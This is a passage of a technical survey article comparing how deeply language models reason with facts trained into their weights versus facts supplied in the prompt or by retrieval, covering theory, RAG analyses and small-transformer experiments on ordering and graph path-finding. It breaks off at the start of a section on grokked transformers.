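# Retrieved and trained-in knowledge in language models, and how deeply each is reasoned with

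## Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. A fact in the answer may come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, in which case it is called parametric knowledge. Contextual knowledge comes from the prompt, the text the model is given when it answers, which can include both what a user typed and what a search retrieved. Most assistants now use both kinds of knowledge, often in the same sentence.

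Some researchers and writers believe that a language model reasons with what it learned in training but mostly just restates what it finds in the prompt. Others believe nearly the opposite, and experiments so far have supported both views. The disagreement is easier to understand after seeing how each kind of fact reaches an answer.

### How training puts a fact into the weights

Training starts from random weights. The training program shows the network a passage, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and works out how much every weight contributed to the error. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This procedure doesn't record facts as such. Training on a sentence that names Camilo José Cela as the winner of the 1989 Nobel Prize in Literature makes "Cela" a little more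 probable after similar openings, and later passages push the same weights in other directions. A model usually needs many exposures to a fact before it can use it, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact in the training data, in any wording.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, and an organisation can use it to add its own documents. But a model can memorise a document without learning to use its contents. Jack Morris, who studies what language models memorise, gave an example in a 2025 talk, *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is*. His team trained a model on an annual financial report of the company 3M until the training error fell to zero, which means that the model had memorised the report. When they then asked it for a poem about 3M in the 2025 fiscal year, it produced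 only the line "The passage of a passage is a poem".

Morris attributes this partly to the material (a financial report looks nothing like users' requests) and partly to the update, which had made the model too specialised. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar, earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li. Models trained repeatedly on one document memorised it but could not answer questions from it until they were trained on many rewrites of the document together with questions and answers. Knowledge "in the weights" therefore ranges from strings that the model can only recite to facts that it can use however they are phrased.

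### How a model reads a prompt

A prompt doesn't change the weights. Each run of the prompt through the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Attention is the part of each layer that lets tokens influence one another. For every token, the layer computes a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. It also computes a query, *q*, for the current token and compares it with the key *kᵢ* of each token up to that point. The result is a weighted sum of the values, Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, where the weight *aᵢ* is proportional to exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) and *d* is the number of entries in each key, so tokens whose keys match the query better contribute more. The serving software keeps the keys and values in the KV cache for as long as the session needs them.

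The model compares each token with all the tokens in its context, so the computation grows with the square of the context's length. Morris counts 16 comparisons for four tokens and 144 for twelve. He also reports that a small Llama model on one graphics processor could generate 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, and 130 a second with 128,000.

An ordinary assistant's weights do not change as it reads. Researchers at NVIDIA, however, have described a form of test-time training in which the model compresses the text it is reading into its weights by predicting the next token.

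Most document collections are too large to fit in a prompt, so developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Su and colleagues describe a system in which a retriever scores each chunk in a collection of text for its relevance to the user's question. The system places the highest-scoring chunks in the prompt beside the question, usually within a template with an instruction to answer from them, and the model generates a response. If the retriever misses the right chunk, the model cannot reason about it. Researchers studying the reasoning therefore often supply a gold context, a prompt with exactly the passages needed, and compare it with closed-book answering, in which the model has only its weights.

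A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the example of asking who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year, then answer "Cela". Or it may answer "Camilo José Cela" at once, in which case it presumably combined the two facts inside the forward pass. Reasoning without written steps is called implicit reasoning.

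Evans calls the unwritten case "out-of-context reasoning", which can be confusing because the name refers to where the reasoning steps are, not where the facts are. Both of Evans's versions use facts from the weights. In the written version, however, once the model has written "born in 1989", the birth year becomes contextual knowledge, and the model reads it by attention like any other text.

### The claim that models reason better from their weights

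Su and colleagues state the claim most sharply. They argue that language models keep most of their knowledge in the weights, especially in the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention, while documents in the prompt change only the keys and values that attention computes. They conclude that models "may never be able to utilize external knowledge as effectively" as their own. They give this as the reason for their own system, which turns each document into a small set of extra weights.

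The premises are sound enough, but they don't establish that models reason less deeply with facts from the prompt. A difference in mechanism doesn't imply a difference in quality, and the information attention gathers from a prompt passes through the same feed-forward layers as everything else. We need measurements to determine whether the resulting reasoning is shallower.

In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues more broadly that models acquire implicit knowledge in training and have "no reliable or scalable way to build implicit knowledge" from what they read afterwards. Implicit knowledge includes the hunches and half-formed patterns that people also have and struggle to put into words. Lee gave ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012. It guessed other writers from five paragraphs and named Lee after four more, but it could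 not point to any phrase or structure that had given him away. Lee takes this as a sign of implicit knowledge. The anecdote shows that training produces such knowledge. It is weaker evidence that prompts cannot, because Lee did not test whether a model given a long sample of an unknown writer's prose could pick out more of that writer's work.

Morris has a practical version of the same idea. He says developers can give a model new information by putting everything in the prompt, retrieving the useful parts, or training it into the weights, and he thinks they neglect the last. Much of his case against long prompts is cost, but he also cites a report by the company Chroma on "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as irrelevant material fills the prompt. On his reading of one comparison from 2025, models failed badly at around 10,000 tokens. When a listener challenged him, Morris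 narrowed his claim. He said that weights are underused for storing knowledge but not necessarily the best place for all of it, and that whether training can beat having the source in the prompt is still an open research question. He expects systems to keep using retrieval in any case. He closed the talk by announcing a company that works on models people can teach, so he has a stake in the question.

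The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has applied the idea in *You Should Write More Online*, which urges people to publish text where AI companies can collect it. Gwern reports uploading source code with heavy documentation so that future models will better suit Gwern's own uses. Much of the essay is about getting one's values and preferences into models before it is too late, and little of it is about reasoning. A comment on the forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning*, evidently by Gwern, is more relevant to reasoning. It describes pretraining and in-context learning (adapting to what the prompt contains, without changing the weights) as additive and "maybe even synergistic". A model already trained on the older essays should be more useful for writing on the same themes, but it still needs the latest style manual in its prompt. This is a much weaker claim than that models only restate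 the text they are given.

Other writers doubt that the advice is worth following. *Don’t write for LLMs, just record everything* considers the gain in usefulness possible but unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* expects that on a sensitive subject such as religion, AI companies' later training will outweigh any argument in the initial training text. Both objections concern whether one person's text affects a model, not how deeply the model reasons with a fact once it has it.

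### The prompt as working memory

The best-known statement of the opposing view comes from Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compares knowledge in the weights to "a hazy recollection of what you read a year ago" and the contents of the prompt to working memory, which the model can access directly. For example, a model asked what happens in a book will often be roughly right, but its answers get much better when the whole chapter is in the prompt.

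Patel had just offered a calculation in support. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. Its KV cache grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, roughly 35 million times as much. The weights may store even less than Patel calculated. Morris and his collaborators estimated that the GPT-style models they tested memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which for 70 billion weights would come to less than 0.02 bits per training token.

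The ratio nevertheless exaggerates the difference, because it compares storage space. A single token carries far less than 320 kilobytes of information, and most of that space holds what the network has computed about the token and its surroundings. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the loss is also less dramatic than it looks because most training tokens contain little or no new information. He still agrees that a model answers questions about a text more precisely when it has the full text in its prompt.

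Karpathy says pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the internal circuits for solving problems, including those that let the model learn from a prompt. He suspects that the knowledge hinders models because they rely on it too much, and he would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core". If he is right, the skill of reasoning has to be in the weights but the facts don't, and a model might reason better with the facts in its prompt.

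In a similar argument about work, *Prosaic Continual Learning* claims that a long prompt, together with notes the model writes for its successors, can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. A commenter objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its prompt but cannot learn to play like the best humans that way, and that a prompt mostly lets a model look things up using skills it already has. The author replied that Claude can play an invented game "somewhat" from its rules and a few sample games, and could improve by keeping notes on its mistakes.

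Karpathy's chapter example and the commenter's chess example do not really contradict each other. The prompt could be a better source than the weights for getting the details of a text right, but a worse one for becoming expert in a subject. Most of the interesting cases lie in between, where a model has a few facts and has to use them.

### A worked example

Here are two invented facts. The only ferry to the island of Skarrow does not run in February. The island's clinic gets all its insulin by that ferry.

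| Kind of answer | Question | Good answer | Reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | When does the Skarrow ferry not run? | In February | 0 |
| One-step inference | Can the clinic take delivery of insulin on 10 February? | No | 1 |
| Multi-step inference | On 31 January the clinic took in enough insulin for three weeks. Will it run out before the next delivery? | Yes, about a week before | 3 |
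| Unprompted application | What should a diabetic visitor pack for a stay from late January to early March? | A list that includes insulin for the whole stay | 2 or more |

Reasoning depth is the number of inference steps between the available facts and the conclusion. The question about the three weeks' supply takes three steps. First, no ferry means no delivery in February. Second, the next delivery can come on 1 March at the earliest, 29 days after the last. Third, 21 days of insulin do not last 29 days. The count depends on how finely one divides the steps, so it is useful for comparing questions within one test but much less useful across tests. Researchers call a question multi-hop if answering it requires chaining two or more facts. The question about the delivery on 10 February is multi-hop, although it takes only one inference.

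The packing list is hard, even though its reasoning is no deeper than that of the question about supplies, because the request for it mentions neither the ferry nor the clinic. The model has to identify both as relevant. People who complain that a model has "read" a document without absorbing it often mean that it failed to use relevant facts the question didn't mention.

Suppose one model has both sentences in its prompt, while a second learned the same facts in training, the ferry from old timetables and the insulin from reports on rural health. Karpathy's view predicts that the first model will do better on the ferry dates and the delivery. The claim under test predicts that the first model will fall behind as the questions require deeper reasoning, and that the second is more likely to put insulin on the packing list. Testing only whether the models know when the ferry stops can't distinguish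 these views. The two sources of knowledge are also never completely separate, because the first model still relies on its weights for the length of February and for what a diabetic needs.

### What can distort a comparison

A fact in the prompt usually appears once, while a famous fact may have appeared thousands of times in training, along with related facts and passages in which people drew conclusions from it. If a model reasons better about Paris than about Skarrow, the reason may be familiarity rather than whether the facts are in the weights or the prompt. An experimenter can equalise the number of exposures to test which route lets the model reason better from the same text, or give each route its best conditions to test which one a developer should choose.

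The amount of text also matters. A closed-book question comes with no irrelevant text, whereas a retrieved fact may come with dozens of irrelevant pages. A model could then do poorly because it failed to find the fact, even if it would have reasoned well from the relevant sentences alone.

Some experimenters let the model write out a chain of thought and others require an immediate answer, and this choice may affect trained-in facts and prompted facts differently. A model that recalls the two Skarrow facts and writes them down before it answers has put them in its own prompt. The comparison is then mostly between two models reading the same sentences, and any remaining difference lies in whether the model recalled the facts at all.

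Instructions can also produce shallow answers. When a RAG template includes an instruction to answer from the passages provided, or a user asks what the documents contain, the model's task is to restate the text. If it reports the ferry timetable and stops, it has followed the instruction, so its answer doesn't show what it could have inferred.

Finally, the fact may already have been in the model's weights. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), a comparison of documents held in the prompt, in a compressed cache and in the weights, points out that earlier work mostly tested question answering on Wikipedia articles that the models had probably seen in pretraining. In such tests, an answer credited to the prompt may come from the weights, and fine-tuning may appear to teach facts that it only helps the model recall. Invented facts, such as the Skarrow ferry, and documents written after a model's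 training data end avoid this problem, but they reintroduce the first difficulty, since nothing in the model's training has prepared it for them.

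## What theory says about reasoning from each source

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, sends every input through the same number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work in sequence before it produces a token. A longer prompt adds work that each layer does in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds. This limits how many dependent steps implicit reasoning can take, however much knowledge the model has.

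Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and each gate computes "not", "and", "or" or a majority vote. The proofs build a small circuit for each part of a layer and join these circuits together, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

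Many tasks in which each step needs the result of the last probably lie outside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives as examples simulating a finite-state machine and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. This is only probable because nobody had proved, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

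A chain of thought lifts the limit, because each forward pass can use every token written so far, starting from its first layer. A result that took all 80 layers to compute can then be the starting point for another 80. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about ten steps for a thousand tokens). Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, and that a polynomial number lets the transformer solve exactly the problems in P, assuming small changes to the standard architecture. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token can also add sequential steps.

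Writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's accuracy in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in which a model with six billion weights scored 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% after fine-tuning to answer without them. In the paper's own tests, written steps helped only on problems that are inherently sequential.

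These theorems don't rule out short chains, because they concern inputs that grow without bound, and a question that combines two or three facts is well within TC⁰. A network can also follow more than one link per layer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can decide whether a path exists between two nodes in a graph if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The intuition is that each round doubles the length of the paths found so far. Once the network has joined single links into two-step paths, it can join those into four-step paths, and ten rounds cover about a thousand steps.

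Doubling favours the prompt because it needs all the links to be available at once. Each fact in a prompt has its own tokens, so a layer can work on all of them in parallel. A fact in the weights has an effect only when something in the input triggers its recall. To name the Nobel laureate of Taylor Swift's birth year without writing out any steps, the network has to recall the year before it can look up the prize. Unless the model learned the combined answer in training, a long chain of trained-in facts should be harder to follow in one pass than the same chain in a prompt. The fixed-depth argument alone therefore gives no reason to expect models to reason more deeply with trained-in facts than with facts in the prompt.

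### How much retrieved text can save

*How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2024) applies the argument to retrieval. Retrieved documents add text but no layers, and unlike a chain of thought, they add no further passes through the model. They can still help if they contain an intermediate result that the model would otherwise have to work out. The paper concludes that a model that can handle reasoning of depth *l* can handle depth *l* + *c* with documents, where *c* is a constant that depends on how good the documents are.

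The theory behind this conclusion treats reasoning as a tree, with the answer at the top and basic facts at the bottom. Each node is a calculation that feeds one or more nodes in the layer above. For example, a language model may have to establish what *General Hospital* is before it can say who plays Jason on the show. A document has probability *p* of replacing a node. Any lower node that fed only the replaced one then becomes unnecessary, so one document can remove a whole branch. If every node in a layer is replaced or unnecessary, the language model can skip that layer and everything below it.

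Let *n* be the number of nodes in the layer above, *q* the probability that a given pair of nodes in adjacent layers has no connection, and *t* the share of the layer above that has already gone. The expected share that goes in the present layer is

*f*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) *qⁿ* (*q*⁻ⁿᵗ − 1 + *t*)

The first term covers nodes that documents replace directly, and the rest covers nodes that are no longer needed. If *p* is below 1 − 1/(*qⁿ* − *n* ln *q*), removal levels off before it includes whole layers.

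Suppose each layer has four nodes and *q* is 0.5, so the threshold is about 0.65. If documents replace 30% of nodes, successive layers down the tree lose 30%, 37%, 39% and 40%, and the share settles at 41%. If the nodes are independent, a layer would then lose all four only about 3% of the time (0.41⁴). If documents replace 70%, the shares are 70%, 82%, 88% and 91%, rising towards 100%. This example is more favourable than the range Liu and colleagues consider, where the threshold is always above 0.7. Documents would have to supply most of the intermediate results, whereas searches mostly return basic information. The gain is therefore small unless a search finds something close to the answer.

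Reading a document also uses layers. Liu and colleagues assume that extracting the result of a node at layer *l* takes λ*l* layers, with λ below 1. If λ is one half, a document that replaces a node at layer 20 saves ten layers. If the model also needs five layers to judge which text is relevant, the saving falls to five. For any node below layer 10, reading then takes more layers than working out the result. The basic facts that searches most often return are near the bottom of the tree, where reading saves the least.

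This argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Nobody has measured λ, and Liu and colleagues themselves call the simple estimate of the computation that reading requires unrealistic once the documents contain irrelevant text, because judging relevance can require three pieces of information, while attention compares tokens in pairs. If a text mentions that Alice is exhausted and Bob is excited, and the question is how Bob feels, the model has to connect "exhausted" with Alice and compare Alice with the Bob of the question before it can ignore the word. They prove that this is hard for a single layer but rely on a conjecture for deeper networks.

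The tree itself was tested only in simulations with assumed values. Experiments with real models show that irrelevant text lowers accuracy. In one comparison, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 67% to 53% when distracting documents accompanied the right one, but this doesn't show that a shortage of layers caused the drop.

More importantly, the tree compares a language model that has documents with one that can work out every node unaided, rather than comparing a fact in the prompt with the same fact in the weights. No language model could work out every node unaided for the Skarrow timetable. The theory assumes that reading a clean document takes fewer resources than inference, so it predicts that good documents deepen reasoning.

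The theory also covers only answers given in a single pass. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many systems that alternate between searching and writing out reasoning. Each written step lets the model use all its layers again.

### Work done before the question

A better argument for the weights is that training can relate facts to each other before anyone asks about them, because the same fact can appear many times alongside different ones. If the training data include the Skarrow timetable, reports on the clinic and a local newspaper's complaint about winter insulin supplies, the weights may hold the conclusion as well as the facts. A question that takes two steps when the facts are in the prompt could then take one lookup. With only the prompt to draw on for both facts, the model has to relate them to each other, and to the rest of its knowledge,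 while it answers.

The order of the prompt can make it harder to reason from retrieved documents. Each token attends only to the text up to that point, so the model processes a document placed before the question with no information about what the user wants. Liu and colleagues found that putting the question both before and after the documents, instead of on only one side, raised Llama 3's accuracy from 41% to 53% when distracting text was present. The same change lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 52% to 44%.

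Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, offer some formal support for the value of connected knowledge. They represent the world as a graph, with entities as points and facts as links, and the model starts out knowing part of it. To answer a question, the model must find a path between two entities, and each retrieval returns a random neighbour of an entity the model chooses. In random graphs with *n* entities, a model whose knowledge consists of small separate clusters needs a number of retrievals that grows at least as fast as √*n*, which is on the order of a thousand for a million entities. Once its knowledge is dense enough to connect most entities in one large cluster, a constant number is enough on average, regardless of *n*.

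The number of retrievals a model needs depends less on how much knowledge it has than on how well that knowledge is connected. In one of Blum and colleagues' constructions, the model's knowledge includes every fact except a single link between two halves of the graph, and the number of retrievals needed to find that link grows in proportion to *n*. But Blum and colleagues count only retrievals, not the model's searches of its own knowledge. The fixed-depth argument implies that these searches are limited in a single pass, so their result only partly supports the precomputation argument.

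Training relates two facts only so far as doing so improves the model's predictions. Morris's model, for example, had memorised the 3M report but could hardly use it. Small transformers sometimes learn to relate facts that training never presented together, either through the geometry of what they store or through grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has fitted the data. But a thousand facts make almost half a million pairs, and far more combinations of three or four, so training is unlikely to have stored the answer to an unusual question that needs several of them.

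Written reasoning weakens the argument further. A model with the ferry and insulin facts in its prompt can write out their implications step by step, doing at answer time much of what training might have done earlier. Having the facts in the weights then mostly saves time. It may still make the model more capable when it has to notice that a fact is relevant, as with the packing list, because the model won't get to the insulin if its chain of thought never mentions the ferry.

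The usefulness of written steps also depends on how training has taught the model to use them. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple transformer that estimates the unknown coefficients of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. The model refines its estimate at every step, using a rule learned in training. If training covered too few different equations, further steps eventually make the error grow. With two examples per unknown and no noise, the paper's formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training equations per unknown. With fewer examples than unknowns, even a well-trained model is left with an error that more steps can't remove. Linear regression is very different from reasoning about text, but the result resembles Karpathy's division between skills in the weights and facts in the prompt.

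### Rewards for staying close to the source

Models might also restate documents because developers have trained them to. After pretraining, developers reward the kinds of answer they want, and for retrieval systems they want answers that the documents support. Li and colleagues describe systems that check each statement against the retrieved evidence, attach citations, or keep every reasoning step within what the evidence contains. A grader can easily confirm a sentence that repeats its source, but a three-step inference takes more work to confirm and leaves more room for dispute. If graders mark unconfirmed inferences as unsupported, a model will learn to leave them out, including the correct ones.

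This is a hypothesis, because the survey shows that developers try to keep answers close to the evidence but not that doing so makes reasoning shallower. An answer can also be faithful to its sources without restating them. Blum and colleagues define a "grounded" algorithm as one that outputs only links it already knew or has retrieved, but the path it assembles from those links can be a new conclusion. The reward would discourage inference only if graders expected the conclusion itself to appear in a document. To test this directly, one could train two copies of the same pretrained model, rewarding one for staying close to the source and the other for reaching correct conclusions, and give both the same gold contexts.

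### What each account predicts

More than one of these accounts may be true of the same model, but they make different predictions about what would create or remove a gap in how deeply it reasons with retrieved and trained-in knowledge.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | Without written steps, accuracy falls as chains lengthen, whether the facts are in the weights or the prompt. Written steps recover much of the loss. | Long chains of new facts succeed in a single pass as often as short ones |
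| Liu and colleagues' tree | In a single pass, documents with intermediate results extend reasoning by a few steps. Documents with only basic facts help little, and irrelevant text reduces the gain. | Basic facts extend reasoning as much as intermediate results do |
| Precomputation | Facts that training presented often and in varied company support better immediate answers than the same facts in a prompt. The gap narrows with written steps, except where the question gives no hint of which facts matter. | The prompt does as well on immediate answers, even for facts with many varied exposures |
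| Training incentive | The gap is small before post-training and grows with rewards for closeness to the source. An explicit request for inferences narrows it. | The gap is just as large in the pretrained model, or unaffected by what the user requests |

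## Small transformers trained from scratch

The precomputation argument is hard to test on a commercial model, whose training data are enormous and mostly secret. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from random weights on invented data, so the researchers know every fact in the training data, how often it appears and which other facts appear with it. These models are not trained on natural language and are trained on only one kind of task, so they provide limited evidence about assistants.

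### Following rules or comparing examples

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, studied how a transformer generalises from labelled examples of artificial objects with two features. Suppose the first feature can be A or B and the second X or W. The model learns that AX and AW have one label and BW has another, and must then label BX, which it has never seen. If it has learned the rule that the first feature decides the label, it gives BX the same label as BW. If it compares whole objects instead, it should choose each label about half the time, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

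The model followed the rule when the three combinations were in the training data. To test the same combinations in the prompt, Chan and colleagues first trained a model on sequences in which the objects and labels kept changing, so it had to read the labels from the prompt. When they then put the three combinations in its prompt, it split its answers evenly between the two labels.

Three combinations can't establish which feature matters, so neither answer is a mistake. The experiment measures a model's tendency rather than its ability. Still, following a rule is closer to what people mean when they say a model has absorbed its material, and in this experiment models tended to follow a rule only when the material was trained into their weights.

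The habit was easy to change. After training on sequences in which the correct answer always depended on the rule, the model followed the rule from its prompt too. Chan and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, using colour and shape words as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The largest, with 70 billion weights, tended to follow the rule when the examples were in its prompt. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with a billion hardly at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that language is full of rule-like structure, and that large models learn from it to look for rules in a prompt. They didn't test how the language models generalise from their weights, because that would have required control over the pretraining data.

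### Putting seven items in order

Someone who hears that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Chris can work out that Anna is taller than Chris. Psychologists call this transitive inference and have studied it in people, monkeys and pigeons.

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, gave a two-layer transformer seven images of handwritten characters with a hidden order, A to G. During training it compared only neighbours, such as B and C. In the weights version, the order stayed the same throughout training and the prompt contained nothing useful. The model learned to compare neighbours and also did better than chance on pairs it had never compared, especially those far apart in the order. In the prompt version, every sequence had a new order, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their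 results. This model compared neighbours well but did no better than chance on other pairs, unless one of the items was at an end of the order.

Its attention patterns showed why. The model attended to the pair in the prompt that matched the question and copied the result. This was enough during training because the prompt always contained the answer. The weights model had nothing to copy, and the simplest way to fit its data was to score each item and compare the scores, which also puts unfamiliar pairs in order. Geerts and colleagues point out that the transitive answer isn't strictly the right one here, since results for neighbours alone don't establish whether the relation extends to other pairs.

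The prompt version no longer failed when the training questions included non-neighbours, or when the model had first practised linear regression on numbers in its prompt, a task that encourages it to place items along a line. The original failure therefore depended on what training had rewarded, and a prompt doesn't in itself prevent this kind of inference.

Geerts and colleagues also asked seven language models for immediate yes-or-no answers about the order of items given in the prompt. Telling the models to imagine the items on a number line helped more than telling them to imagine a circle, except with the smallest model. The difference was largest when the order in the prompt conflicted with real-world knowledge.

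Unlike the models above, the transformers in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could write out intermediate steps. They were first trained to work step by step through ordering problems given in the prompt, then fine-tuned on a single order of seven items. On the fine-tuned order, they needed no more steps for distant pairs than for close ones, and were more accurate on the distant pairs. On new orders in the prompt, they were less accurate on distant pairs and needed more steps. Forty human participants showed the same contrast in accuracy, and took longer over distant pairs only when the order was new.

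Large language models mostly behaved the same way. Russin and colleagues compared familiar orders, such as countries by population, with invented ones, such as people by height. For 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between items in familiar orders and fell with distance in invented ones. When the prompt reversed a real-world order, models answering immediately tended to follow the order learned in training. Letting the models reason in writing raised accuracy in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

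This is close to what the precomputation argument predicts. Russin and colleagues also found that the prompt and the weights can compete during learning. When they fine-tuned a network on an order that was also in its prompt, disabling the attention heads that read the prompt helped the network do better later on unfamiliar pairs from its weights alone. A model seems to learn a fact less thoroughly if it can read the answer in its prompt during training.

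### Finding a path from its far end

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested much longer chains. They used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from a central node, the root. The model gets the last node of one path, the leaf, and has to output the path from the root to that leaf. For example, if a path goes from the root through P and Q to the leaf R, the model gets R and has to output P, Q, R.

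Choosing P is the hard part, because the root links to every path. The model has to work back from R to Q to P before it can output anything. The rest is trivial, because each node after the root has only one link onward.

Ordinary training makes the first node harder to learn. While learning to predict Q, the model can see the correct P before it, so it soon learns to follow the only link onward. That rule predicts every node except the first, so the later nodes stop producing errors that could teach the model to work backwards. The model has to learn the whole chain of lookups from its errors on the first node. Learning half the chain doesn't make its guesses more accurate, so training can't reinforce partial progress. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the necessary computation to grow exponentially with the length of the path.

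Bachmann and Nagarajan devised the task in 2024 and put the graph in the prompt. Each example had a new graph with randomly named nodes and its links listed in random order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their transformer chose the first node at random even on a graph with two paths of five nodes.

They then trained the model to store a graph in its weights, drawing all the training and test examples from one fixed graph. Some training examples were single links, which together covered the whole graph in both directions. Others gave a leaf and asked for its path, and these covered 75% of the paths. The test used the remaining 25%, whose links the model had seen one at a time but never as a path. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer predicted the first node of these unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, where a random guess would be right about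 once in 10,000 tries. It succeeded even when the path examples trained it to predict only the first node, so training on the later nodes could not have helped it.

The model wrote no intermediate steps. Its input did include a few filler tokens after the leaf, but these don't add rounds of layers.

The two versions differ in the task as well as in where the graph is. The prompt version requires a procedure that works on any graph, including one the model has never seen, while the weights version requires the model to know a single graph that it saw repeatedly in training. Accuracy began to rise only after a couple of thousand passes through the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other.

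The failure with the prompt is also a failure of one training method to teach the procedure. Transformers can learn the prompt version if they are trained to predict several nodes at once without seeing the correct earlier ones. A model that could write the path backwards from the leaf would need to follow only one link at a time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on a fixed body of facts can prepare a model for questions that require many steps, but much weaker evidence that a model that already knows how to follow links would do so less well in a prompt.

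### Two ways to store a link

The success with the graph in the weights is surprising if one thinks of a model's knowledge as a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call such a table associative memory. Let Φ(*u*) be the embedding of node *u*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and let *f*(*u*)[*v*] be the score the model gives to *v* as the node that follows *u*. In associative memory,

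*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*), where *W* ≈ Σ Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ

and the sum runs over all the links in the graph. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, so the product of any two different ones is close to zero. The score is therefore high if the graph has a link from *u* to *v* and close to zero otherwise. The table contains the link between P and Q and the link between Q and R, but its score for P and R is no higher than for two nodes on different paths. To get from R to P, the model has to use the table twice, and on a path of ten links it would have to learn a long series of lookups with no feedback along the way.

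The alternative is geometric memory, which in its simplest form has no separate table:

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

Here the arrangement of the embeddings encodes the links. Nodes that are close together in the graph have embeddings that point in similar directions, even if they never appeared together in training. If the embeddings of all the nodes on a path point in roughly the same direction, the model can find the first node with one comparison instead of a series of lookups, by choosing the neighbour of the root whose embedding best matches the leaf's.

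Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained models, where a leaf's embedding was closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths. The arrangement appeared even when they trained a model only on single links, without any path-finding. After they fine-tuned that model to find the first node, it succeeded on unseen paths. It failed when they froze the embeddings so that it could store the links only as a table.

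Linear algebra explains part of this. Let *A* be the matrix that has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of *A*ˡ count the routes of *l* links between two nodes. As *l* grows, *A*ˡ is increasingly determined by the leading eigenvectors of *A*, which are those with the largest eigenvalues. In a simplified two-layer network, the embeddings converged to the leading eigenvectors of a closely related matrix, so they reflected long routes even though the network was trained only on single links.

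Nobody has explained why a full transformer learns the geometric arrangement when it could use a table. On small graphs, a wide network can learn the table in two training steps, while the geometry takes about a hundred. On sparse graphs like these, the geometry also takes up about as much space as the table. Recall from geometric memory is approximate, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this kind of memory may lead a model to associate unrelated things.

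Geometric memory is a clear case of precomputation, but the evidence comes from symbolic tasks on a few kinds of graph. Results have been mixed when models must immediately answer multi-hop questions in ordinary language.

### Combining facts after very long training

Finding a path repeats one kind of link, but most multi-hop questions combine different kinds, such as "Where was the festival's founder born?" In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts that can be combined in this way. They call the basic facts atomic ("the festival's founder is Ada", "Ada was born in Oslo") and the combinations inferred ("the festival's founder was born in Oslo"). The model had to complete an inferred fact directly, without first writing the intermediate answer, "Ada".

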